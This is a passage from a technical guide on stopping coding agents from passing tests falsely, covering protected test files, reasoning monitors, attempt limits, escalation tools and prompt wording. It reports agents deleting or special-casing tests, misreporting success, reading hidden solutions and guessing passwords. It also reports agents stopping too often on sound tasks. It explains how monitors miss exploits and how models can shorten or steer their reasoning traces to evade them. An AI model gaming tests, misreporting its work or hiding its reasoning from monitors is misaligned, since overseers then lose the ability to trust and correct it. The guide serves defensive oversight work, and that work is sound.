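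New tests written by the agent should not count towards acceptance, because their presence proves little. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found weak or no explicit checks in 80.2%. Milanese and colleagues found that only 6.4% of the individual tests agents added had no assertion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Banik also counts weak checks and looks at changes to files rather than complete tests.

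Agents also often use mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, in their tests. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. A program can pass a test that uses mocks and still fail with the real component.

The operator should run the diff check on the final version of the work. In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026), the share of pull requests whose test files changed again after the first submission ranged from 4% for Codex to 59% for Devin. The study's data could not distinguish later changes made by agents from those made by people.

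### Letting the agent propose a test change

A complete ban on test edits leaves no way to correct a faulty test. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug-repair system that blocks changes to test folders and shows its agents only the project's own files. Three programmers inspected 800 runs by hand and found seven cases of cheating on the tests. The experiment did not include runs without these protections, so it does not show how much they contributed to the low rate.

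The system solved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when given the official tests written by people, and 68.0% when a model wrote the tests first. It solved 93.3% of the tasks for which all the model-written tests were valid, so faulty tests account for most of the difference. Han and colleagues note that the system cannot correct a test once the loop has started, and that it keeps trying to pass an unsolvable test until it reaches its limit.

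An operator can avoid much of this by updating the affected tests before the loop starts. For faults that appear later, the agent can propose a change in a separate file, giving the test's name, the old and new expected results, and the sentence in the specification that supports the new result. If a reviewer approves the change, the operator makes the edit. Until then, the checker keeps using the original test.

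Such a route would also save good edits that a ban would reject. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the test assertion in the machine-learning library, it corrected an error. The model had disobeyed its instructions, but Gabor and colleagues observe that correcting a faulty test is arguably desirable. A reviewer could quickly approve a correction like that, and the agent would have less reason to special-case the faulty test.

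Proposals will not reveal every outdated test. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) distinguishes tests that fail after a change, tests that still pass but no longer check the new behaviour, and tests not yet written. An agent will notice the failing tests because they block it, and it can add missing ones in new files. But if a specification starts to require milliseconds, a test that rounds to whole seconds keeps passing, and nothing in the loop flags it. The operator has to look for such tests whenever the specification changes.

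The reviewer's reply to a proposal is a kind of failure message. Replying "The test stands" reveals little, but explaining why the proposed value is wrong may reveal the right one. As with other failure messages, it is safer for the reviewer to add any missing requirement to the specification and then quote it.

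## Monitoring the agent's reasoning and actions

Tests show what a program does and diffs show what changed, but not why the agent changed it. A monitor, which reads the agent's reasoning, actions or edits and flags suspected false passes, can often find the reason. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a session in which an agent had to update a project's integration tests, which check that the project's parts work together. The agent noted in its reasoning trace that it had removed a failing test, but its report to the user listed the integration tests as converted, with a tick beside them. A diff check would have found the missing test, but only the transcript, the full record of the session, shows that the agent knew about the removal when it claimed success.

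In another session, the agent considered whether to fix the type errors in some test files or add a comment that turns off type checking, and chose the comment because it was quicker. A trace can also record an agent's doubts about a test. If the agent writes that a test contradicts the specification and then special-cases it, the operator learns about a false pass and a probable fault in the test.

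The order of events in the transcript also matters. Agents in Zhang's sample often justified skipping a test by claiming that it was failing before they started, but they rarely checked. A monitor can see from the transcript whether the agent ever ran that test on the original code. A special case for the year 1900 looks much more suspicious if the agent wrote it just after receiving a failure message containing that year.

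### Reading the reasoning, the actions or both

The case for monitoring an agent's reasoning goes back to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025), which found that monitors were far more effective when they could see a coding agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions.

Later work mostly supports monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which monitors answered questions about another model's behaviour, such as whether it had tried to get around the checks on a coding task. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and outputs. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in small models that pass each piece of text through the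 same layers several times.

Monitoring the reasoning alone is not enough, though. When OpenAI told its models to secretly carry out sabotage during a coding task, monitors that could see the actions did better than monitors that saw only the reasoning. OpenAI gives its production monitor both, and operators who have access to both should do the same.

### Setting up a monitor

The monitor should run after the checker has accepted the work and before anyone uses it. It needs the specification, the tests, the final diff, the agent's closing report and the full transcript, including the commands the agent ran and their output. Running it only on accepted work saves money, because the checker has already rejected the rest.

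The monitor should answer a narrow question, such as "Did the agent pass any test by a means that the specification does not support, and does the submitted work still depend on it?" It should also quote the step that supports its answer so that a reviewer can find it quickly.

Zhong and colleagues' prompt for ImpossibleBench is a useful model. It puts the specification above the tests and warns about common excuses, such as maintaining backward compatibility. It also states that giving up is acceptable, so an agent that stops and reports a faulty test should not trigger a flag.

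The operator then needs a threshold for flagging. Zhong and colleagues told their monitor to answer "cheating" whenever it was unsure, which catches more false passes but raises more false alarms. Zhang had the judge record separately whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was close and whether the case was severe. A second model then built the best argument that a severe case was innocent before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. An operator could use the same method to remove weak flags before a person sees them.

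In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above, which covers actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. It flagged another 13.6% of tasks, or about 7,400, at severity 1 or 2. OpenAI usually classes overclaimed success as low severity, so a threshold designed to catch dangerous actions would miss most false passes.

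Once the monitor raises a flag, the operator has three main options:

- Block the work, so that nobody merges or deploys it.
- Rerun the task with a fresh agent that has no notes from the flagged attempt.
- Send the transcript and diff to a person, with the quoted step marked.

Blocking should be automatic, because a delay usually does little harm. A person should then decide whether the flag is correct, and fix the test if the agent was right to doubt it. If an agent can delete data or deploy code during its session, a monitor that runs only at the end is too late. OpenAI's system for Astra can alert people with the power to stop the work.

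### Why a flag should not become a failure message

Returning the monitor's finding to the agent, for example by telling it to remove the special case for 1900, could help the agent evade the monitor. An honest agent might look up the calendar rule, but one that is trying to pass might move the two exceptional years into a data file or stop mentioning the tests in its reasoning. The monitor would become part of the checker, and the loop would keep any solution that got past both the monitor and the original checks.

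This can happen even if the agent learns nothing from the flag. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of false passes, and an agent produces a false pass every time it tries a certain task. If the first flag sends the work to a person, 40% of these false passes get through. If each flag instead starts a fresh attempt, up to five in all, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. The 92% figure assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, but even if they aren't, retries will help a false pass get through unless the monitor catches the same trick every time.

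A task that has been flagged once should therefore go to a reviewer even if the monitor clears the rerun. The rerun is still useful, because it may give the reviewer an honest solution to accept in place of the flagged one.

Model developers face the same problem on a larger scale, because training a model against a monitor can make its traces less revealing. Running a retry loop does not change the model, but the operator should still keep the monitor's verdicts out of prompts, shared notes and any examples used for later training.

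### What monitors caught in ImpossibleBench

Every pass on an impossible task is a false pass, so these tasks are convenient for measuring detection. Zhong and colleagues collected 193 passing transcripts from the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, which each involve a single program file, and 2,371 from the impossible SWE-bench tasks, which involve whole projects.

| Tasks | Monitor | False passes caught |
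|---|---|---|
| Single-file (LiveCodeBench) | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 86–89% |
| Multi-file (SWE-bench) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42–50% |
| Multi-file (SWE-bench) | Claude Opus 4 | 57–65% |

The monitors missed many false passes on the larger tasks even though they were instructed to flag anything doubtful. One miss was the database change described earlier, which Claude Opus 4.1 justified as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted the excuse because the program supported both the old and the new setting names. Its prompt already included a warning about this exact excuse, so a longer list of warnings may not solve the problem.

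The false-alarm rate is less certain. Zhong and colleagues also ran the monitors on 2,850 passing transcripts from the ordinary tasks, where most passes should be genuine. They read some of the flagged transcripts and found that most showed real cheating, including edited tests and special cases. The share of ordinary transcripts flagged is therefore only an upper bound on the false-alarm rate.

An operator can measure both rates in the same way, using false passes on impossible versions of the project's own tasks and genuine solutions that a person has read. With 60 known false passes, a measured detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

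### TRACE and the habits of weak monitors

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a broader test called TRACE. It contains 517 coding sessions, of which 249 are honest and the rest contain one or more of 54 kinds of exploit. Claude Code wrote the sessions, and three software engineers checked them and discarded about a fifth.

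GPT-5.2, the best model, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it compared them in groups. These figures are macro F1 scores, not the share of exploits caught. Macro F1 also penalises false alarms and averages the results for exploited and honest sessions. With TRACE's mix of exploited and honest sessions, a monitor that never flagged anything would score about 33%, so 45% is a poor result.

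Comparing sessions improved the models' results, and they identified the type of exploit more accurately when most sessions in a group were honest. An operator could therefore show the monitor a new session alongside several that a person has already approved, although the longer prompt would cost more.

Deshpande and colleagues also examined why models missed exploits. Some monitors treated a session as honest because the simulated user had accepted the result. Others trusted agents that openly described their shortcuts, or dismissed an exploit as poor engineering. The monitor's instructions can state that a false pass is still false even if the user accepted the result or the agent disclosed the shortcut.

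When Claude Opus 4.5 monitored sessions one at a time, every flag it raised was correct, but it missed most of the exploits. Such a model would suit an operator who has little time for review, but a monitor that flags more would be better for code where a false pass would do serious harm.

False alarms can also come from work the agent has undone. On coding tasks with impossible constraints, OpenAI's monitor sometimes flagged honest runs by GPT-5.6 Sol because their traces contained hacks that the model later removed. This is why the question suggested above asks whether the submitted work still depends on the suspect step.

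### How often real sessions contain severe cases

Benchmarks contain far more false passes than ordinary work does. Zhang examined about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat dataset and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, using a judge model to detect two behaviours: overselling, which means giving the user a false or overconfident account of the work, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a test, review or other check without permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production.

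| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The two sources differ so much that neither figure is a safe estimate for another team. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one SWE-chat user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. The study also did not count false passes directly. An agent can oversell correct work, and a special case can pass unnoticed without any false statement to the user.

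Zhang found omissions harder to detect than actions. The judge has to check the whole transcript to establish that an agent never ran a required review. A simple script can do part of this check more reliably by listing the commands the agent ran and comparing them with its report.

### How many flags will be correct

Suppose the checker accepts 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are false passes. A monitor that detects 60% of false passes and raises false alarms on 5% of genuine solutions will flag 12 false passes (20 × 0.60) and 49 genuine solutions (980 × 0.05). Only about one flag in five is correct, and the monitor misses eight false passes.

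If the operator rejects all flagged work unread, the loop loses 49 genuine solutions to prevent 12 false passes. Under the break-even rule, this is worthwhile only if a false pass does more than about four times as much harm as a genuine solution does good. If a person instead spends ten minutes reviewing each flag, few genuine solutions are lost, but the review takes about ten hours, or 51 minutes for each false pass found.

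Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Case | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| Detection rises to 90% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Only 5 of the 1,000 are false passes | 3 | 50 | 6% |

Reducing false alarms saves the reviewer far more work than improving detection, although it doesn't catch the eight missed cases. The last row shows a drawback of combining measures. If hidden tests and protected files have removed most false passes, nearly all the remaining flags will be false alarms, and reviewers may stop reading them carefully.

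Large organisations keep the number of alerts manageable by setting a high threshold. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from its own deliberate tests. The monitor also caught every case that employees had reported separately, though those cases are probably easier to detect than the ones employees miss.

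### How informative traces remain

A monitor that reads reasoning traces depends on models continuing to write revealing ones. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models, mostly because it wrote shorter traces, some of them empty. It could also do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Adding a special case for one test input takes little thought, so a capable model may well do it without explaining it in the trace.

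Monitoring also depends on how a model words its reasoning. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often stated that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but it left the monitor with less evidence. Much of the gap on these tasks closed when Astra wrote longer traces. An operator who can choose how much a model reasons may therefore get better monitoring by paying for a higher setting.

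Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its trace. OpenAI told models, for example, to avoid certain words or alternate capital and small letters. In traces of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When told not to reason about a history question, Astra filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a desk and still answered correctly.

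This shows that the model can hide its reasoning when told to, not that it does so in ordinary coding work. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the reasoning for a hard problem inside unrelated text. In one test, however, mentioning that a monitor would read the trace led Astra to shorten it, and Astra then sometimes escaped detection. It is safer not to mention the monitor in the agent's instructions.

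Other developers report smaller changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though the model's traces remain readable and informative. Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's control over its traces. The companies use different tests, so these results do not show which model is easiest to monitor.

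A readable reasoning trace may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to arithmetic problems often came with invalid reasoning, particularly on harder problems. There is good reason to inspect the work when a trace looks suspicious, but a clean trace is weak evidence that the work is genuine.

### When the provider returns only a summary

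Many operators cannot read an agent's full reasoning trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries, while Anthropic offers several display modes, including one that returns the raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding traces. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

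Outside evaluators face the same restriction. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it compared Astra's traces with those of the older GPT-5.5. Davies and Bearman recommend giving raw traces to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified third parties, but this access would not help an ordinary company running a retry loop.

A summary of the agent's reasoning may leave out the one sentence where the agent admits to special-casing a test. An operator who has only summaries should rely mainly on the agent's actions, which still show edited tests, opened answer files and code written just after a failure message. The operator should measure the detection rate with the same access the monitor will have in use, since a rate measured with full traces would be too high.

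OpenAI now runs its own monitor on all external sessions in which Astra uses tools. The monitor has access to the full reasoning, but it checks for general misconduct and has no information about which shortcuts a particular project forbids, so it does not replace the operator's own check.

### What monitoring costs

The main advantage of monitoring over hiding tests or shortening messages is that it withholds very little of the information the agent uses to fix its work. The agent receives the same failure messages and can run the same tests, so it should solve as many tasks as before. The loop loses genuine solutions only when a false alarm blocks them and no one corrects the mistake.

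OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute needed to monitor all tool-using Astra sessions as significant. A long session can fill a monitor's context window, and getting a second opinion on each flag takes more compute. Reading only accepted work reduces the compute needed, as does using a cheaper model first and a stronger one for doubtful cases. However, the stronger model cannot catch false passes that the cheaper one missed.

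A monitor that reads a finished session also delays acceptance by at least its reading time. This rarely matters for a change that won't be reviewed until the next morning, but if the monitor flags an urgent repair, human review can hold it up for hours. The operator should decide in advance who may release blocked work.

Transcripts can contain source code, customer records and passwords. In one of OpenAI's simulated sessions, Astra found a service's secret token while investigating duplicate notifications and used it to read Slack messages. A transcript of such a session could expose the token to the monitor's provider and to every reviewer. The operator should remove known secrets from each transcript before it leaves the agent's environment, limit who can read the transcripts and delete them after a set period. If the code is not allowed to leave the company, the monitor has to run on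 the company's own computers, which may mean using a weaker model.

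## Limiting attempts and letting the agent stop and report

An agent that reads only "rejected" cannot tell whether its program is wrong, the specification is incomplete or the test is faulty. If the loop ends only on a pass, the agent has to keep trying, and it can finish a task with a faulty test only by getting a false pass. An operator who shortens failure messages or hides tests should therefore also limit the number of attempts and give the agent an acceptable way to end the task without passing.

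Agents seldom give up on their own. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined how command-line coding agents respond to their own errors. When a recovery failed, the agent stopped immediately in 18% of cases and otherwise carried on without progress. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fake evidence.

### Retries on a task the agent cannot solve

Suppose a task's faulty tests always fail an honest program, and each attempt has a 2% chance of a false pass. The chance of at least one false pass in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98^*n*. The table compares this task with two that the agent can solve honestly.

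| Attempts allowed | False pass, 2% per attempt | Genuine solution, 40% per attempt | Genuine solution, 5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 78% | 14% |
| 5 | 10% | 92% | 23% |
| 10 | 18% | 99% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | over 99.9% | 64% |

Raising the limit from five attempts to twenty only slightly increases the chance of success on the task with a 40% chance per attempt, but it more than triples the chance of a false pass on the impossible task. A low limit mainly reduces the chance of success on hard tasks like the one in the last column.

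These figures assume that every attempt carries the same risk. If the 2% comes from one impossible task in fifty on which the agent always cheats at once, the rate stays at 2% no matter how many attempts the operator allows. Real agents fall between these two cases, and they often cheat early. Half of the 55 false passes that Ghosh examined came from a special case that the model had written by its fourth turn, and in 16 the agent wrote it before running any test. The number of failed test runs beforehand did not distinguish these runs from the others. The agents had read the test file and seen the faulty assertion.

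Zhong and colleagues' retry results fit this. Extra submissions raised the average false-pass rate on conflicting tasks only from 33% to 38%, so most false passes did not depend on retries. A limit on attempts is a weak defence when agents can read the tests. It probably helps more when the tests are hidden, because the agent then needs rejections to learn anything about them, but neither experiment tested this.

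### How many attempts to allow

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested five repair tools with three low-cost models, allowing up to ten repairs per task. The first three or four repairs brought most of the improvement, and gains were close to zero after five to seven. The results for code translation are the most useful because they come from held-out tests. In those results, the number of tasks solved rose by 31.7% with the first repair, 1.5% with the second, 1.2% with the third and at most 0.5% with any later one.

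*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) also found that the first two of four repairs brought most of the total gain, 76% to 95% across seven models on short Python problems. On one benchmark, successive repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash added 23.0, 5.0, 1.6 and 0.4 percentage points.

An operator can apply the break-even rule to each extra attempt. If 5% of tasks are impossible and each attempt at them has a 2% chance of a false pass, an extra attempt adds about 0.1 false passes per 100 tasks. If all of Flash's gains were genuine, the third repair is worthwhile unless a false pass does more than 16 times as much harm as a genuine solution does good. For the fourth repair, the limit is 4 times. But if a quarter of the fourth repair's gain consists of false passes, it adds 0.3 genuine solutions and 0.2 false passes per 100 tasks, and the limit drops to 1.5 times.

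Both studies used short tasks and models that are weak by current standards. A strong agent on a large project may gain more from later attempts, although longer searches in SpecBench generally failed to close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. Three to five attempts is a sensible starting limit. The operator can then use hidden tests to measure the share of tasks solved after each attempt, plot the results, and move the limit to where the curve flattens.

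### When to restart without the history

The limit should count fresh starts as well as repairs, since either can end in a false pass. Small models often did better with fresh starts than with repairs, and the Lean comparison had similar results. On a large project, though, an agent that starts fresh loses what it learned from reading the code.

*PAUSE* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a failed run is rewound to the point before the agent's first edit. The agent keeps what it learned about the project but loses the failed repair, and a second model gives it a new plan. Of 223 failed tasks, rewinding with a new plan recovered 79. A full restart with the same plans recovered 81 but took twice as many model calls. Rewinding without a new plan recovered only 9, so the plan mattered much more than how much history the agent kept.

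*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) makes a mathematical case for clearing the history. In its example, an attempt succeeds 76.1% of the time with a clean history and 11.3% of the time when the history contains a failure. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is then 98.6% if the history is cleared after each failure, and 81.2% if the agent keeps it. But the calculation assumes that every fresh attempt has the same 76.1% chance. A task the agent has already failed is probably harder than average, so the real benefit of restarting should be smaller.

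A reasonable default is to rewind or restart when two repairs in a row fail on the same requirement, or when the agent submits nearly the same program again. If the new attempt also fails on that requirement, the task should go to a person, because the requirement or its test may be wrong.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

The standard instructions in ImpossibleBench told agents to stop if a test contradicted the specification, but the loop gave them no way to do so. It ran for a fixed number of turns and returned a failure message after each failed submission. Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting the text `flag_for_human_intervention`. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's false-pass rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

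Operators can easily recreate the original problem with a command such as `/goal`, which sends the agent back to work whenever it tries to stop. The condition for finishing should therefore allow either a pass or a report that names the conflict.

Zhong and colleagues describe the loss on ordinary tasks as relatively small. If 5% of an operator's tasks had conflicting tests, GPT-5's 45-point fall would prevent 2.25 false passes per 100 tasks. Losing one genuine solution per 100 tasks would then be worthwhile if a false pass did at least 0.44 times as much harm as a genuine solution does good. If only 1% of tasks had conflicting tests, a false pass would have to do at least 2.2 times as much harm as a genuine solution does good.

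An agent can be allowed to keep working after it files a report. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models a tool for reporting a faulty test. After using it, they could continue and submit an honest program. The tasks were the nine EvilGenie problems with defective tests, and each condition had 360 runs.

| What the agent received | Runs with reward hacking |
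|---|---|
| No extra help | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| A written policy against gaming tests | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

These rates overstate false passes, because Gomez counted every edit to a test file as hacking even if the submitted program was correct. With both measures in place, only the two Gemini models hacked, out of eight models tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither, so operators should test the combination on the model they use.

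Agents solved 50.6% of problems without the measures and 52.5% with both, although the margin of error allows for a loss of up to five points. With both measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a fault in more than half of its runs and solved about as many problems as it did without them. If the agent can continue after reporting a fault, a mistaken report does little harm.

### Tasks that the environment blocks

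An agent may also need help because of its environment. If the operator has protected a file that the agent needs to edit, the agent may know the right repair but be unable to save it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Knowing When to Stop* by adding faults to 102 solvable repair tasks. Some faults, such as a read-only source folder, needed outside help, while others cleared after one or two retries.

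When a fault needed outside help, the eight models had enough evidence to recognise this after an average of 7.5 steps, but then made another 39 tool calls. In 34.0% of runs they used all 80 steps of their budget. Some guessed passwords or disabled tests, and all of these unsafe actions came after the evidence was sufficient. Giving the models a tool for handing the task to a person cut the share of runs that used the whole budget to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe actions after the evidence was sufficient from 3.9% to 0.7%.

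The tool also prevented some solutions. In ten runs, the agent handed over the task because of a fault that would have cleared by itself, and submitted no repair. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Requiring the agent to retry once or twice before reporting an environment fault should prevent most of these losses.

Qwen3-Coder-30B seldom used the tool. Chen, Zhao and colleagues added a simple program that detected telltale sequences of errors, such as a denied edit followed by a refused change of permissions, and reminded the model to review its options. On a separate set of tasks, the handover rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then repaired the environment and let the agent continue, and the share of blocked tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

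### Instructions that rule out an exploit

Changing a prompt's wording takes almost no effort. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest instructed the agent to follow the specification, pass all tests and leave the tests unmodified. The strictest omitted the demand to pass, instructed the agent to stop and explain any flawed test, and forbade shaping the code to fit it. GPT-5's false-pass rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. Ordinary pass rates did not differ significantly. Wording mattered less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's false-pass rate was 66% with a loose prompt and 54% with a strict one.

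The most effective sentence Ghosh tested was "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." With it, Claude Sonnet 5.5's false passes fell from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks. Telling the model that a person would review its work, or that the session was recorded, reduced them to 6. The rule also follows the earlier recommendation not to mention a monitor.

The tone of a rejection may also matter. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) introduced AgentPressureBench, a set of 34 machine-learning tasks in which the agent can read the answers used for its public score. A simulated user reports the score after each round and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds. Agents exploited the answers in 403 of 1,326 runs across 13 models, including at least one run on every task.

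On three of the tasks, the researchers varied the user's tone. The first exploit came at round 19.7 on average under mild encouragement, but at round 4.1 under insistent messages such as "This still is not enough!!!" The programs also ranked lower on private data under the insistent messages. Openly abusive messages led to later exploitation than insistent ones. An automated rejection should state the result without urging the agent on.

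The same small experiment tested two warnings. All 12 runs exploited the answers under the standard prompt. Nine of 12 did when the prompt described the answers as part of a held-out test, and one of 12 did when it forbade using them for training or prediction. These rates are imprecise with so few runs, but one failure shows why the softer wording was inadequate. Claude Opus 4.6 decided that it should not train on the answers, then copied them into its submission, scoring 1.00 on the public data and 0.01 on the private data.

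### Exploits that the prompt does not name

Each of those successful instructions described the exploit the researchers were measuring, but an operator cannot list every exploit in advance. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested how much a vaguer warning helps. For 89 command-line tasks, they put the solution and the tests in a folder called `admin/`, with software that recorded any access. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened or changed the planted files.

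| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read `admin/` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

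(The column headings paraphrase the prompts.)

A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, and naming the type of weakness removed most of the rest. Gemini's rate rose after the general warning, although that could be due to chance. In one run, Gemini reasoned that copying the planted solution was valid problem-solving.

The first column partly reflects missing rules. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid opening them, and in one report Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution. Even an exact rule leaves gaps. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of `admin/` but considered whether it could still run the scripts there.

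Prompts therefore reduce exploits that they don't name, but far less reliably than removing access does. The best prompts include the principle, known exploits as examples and an alternative, such as reporting the conflict. Operators should not expect newer models to need less guidance. Roth and colleagues also ran the four models other than Gemini on ImpossibleBench, where the models exploited 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks.

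### Asking what the agent did

Asking the agent for a report is useful even after a pass. Ghosh's agents normally finished as soon as their program passed, and Sonnet and Opus never mentioned the special case in their visible text in 52 false passes. When Ghosh asked for a final report on what the agent had changed and why, the three Claude models admitted it in all 55 of their false passes. Agents in real sessions sometimes misreport their work, so a report that admits nothing proves little, but asking takes only one more turn.

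A report that asks for help should name the disputed test or requirement, quote the conflicting sentence of the specification, and list what the agent has finished and checked. Agents tend to leave out the last item. In the blocked-environment experiment, a model judge rated 74.1% of the handover reports as sufficient for a person to act on, and nearly all the others fell short because they described the agent's progress incompletely.

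An agent that can't see the tests may be unable to identify a faulty one. It should be allowed to report that its program seems to meet every requirement but that the checker still rejects it. A person can then read the full failure output, which the agent never sees, and decide whether the program or the checker is wrong.

### Rationing hidden results

Teachers faced a similar problem with students who submit programs repeatedly. *The Marmoset Project*, from the University of Maryland, describes a system that rations access to the instructor's hidden tests. A student whose program passes all the public tests may use a token to learn how many hidden tests it passed and the names of the first two it failed. Students usually have two or three tokens and get each one back 24 hours after using it. The University of Waterloo normally gives students three tokens per question and restores one every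 12 hours.

Maryland advises students who fail a hidden test to write their own test that reproduces the failure before fixing the code. They can then be fairly confident in the fix when they spend another token. The university does not report a comparison with unlimited access, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

A fixed number of tokens per task could change how an agent works, but a waiting period would do little. The operator can also require the agent to write a new test before using each token. The test must follow from the specification and fail on the rejected program. Rationing tokens also reduces what the checker reveals. If only three rejections in a loop of ten attempts report how many tests passed, the worst-case bound requires about 460 tests instead of 1,320.

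### Checking that agents do not stop too often

An agent that reports every task as faulty will never produce a false pass, so the operator also has to measure how often the agent stops on sound tasks. In Gomez's results, 153 of 154 reports correctly identified the fault. But the models had the reporting tool only on defective problems, and sound problems appeared only in the baseline, so the results don't show how often the models would report a sound problem as faulty.

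*AgentAbstain* (2026) addresses this by pairing tasks where the agent should act with tasks where it should hold back, and scoring each pair as a unit. For a retry loop, each pair can be a sound task and an impossible version of it. The agent gets credit only if it solves the first and reports that the second is impossible, so an agent that always stops or always persists won't score well. Adding a few tasks with temporary faults would also catch agents that give up too soon.

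The time people spend reviewing reports depends heavily on how many tasks are impossible. Suppose that an agent reports 80% of impossible tasks and 4% of sound ones, and that a person needs ten minutes to review each report. If 50 tasks in 1,000 are impossible, the person reads 40 correct reports and 38 mistaken ones, which takes 13 hours. Suppose also that half of the correctly reported tasks would otherwise have ended in false passes, and that the agent would have solved half of the wrongly reported ones. Stopping then prevents 20 false passes and loses 19 genuine solutions. Before counting the reviewer's time, the benefit and the loss roughly cancel if preventing a false pass matters about as much as keeping a genuine solution.

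If only 10 tasks in 1,000 are impossible, the person reads 8 correct reports and about 40 mistaken ones. Letting the agent stop prevents 4 false passes but loses about 20 genuine solutions, so it is worthwhile only if a false pass does at least five times as much harm as a genuine solution does good. The person can recover some of the lost solutions by correcting mistaken reports and sending those tasks back with the relevant sentence of the specification.

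To measure these rates instead of assuming them, the operator can rerun a random sample of stopped tasks that a person has judged sound, this time without the option to stop, and score the results on hidden tests. The share solved shows how many genuine solutions are lost when the agent is allowed to stop.
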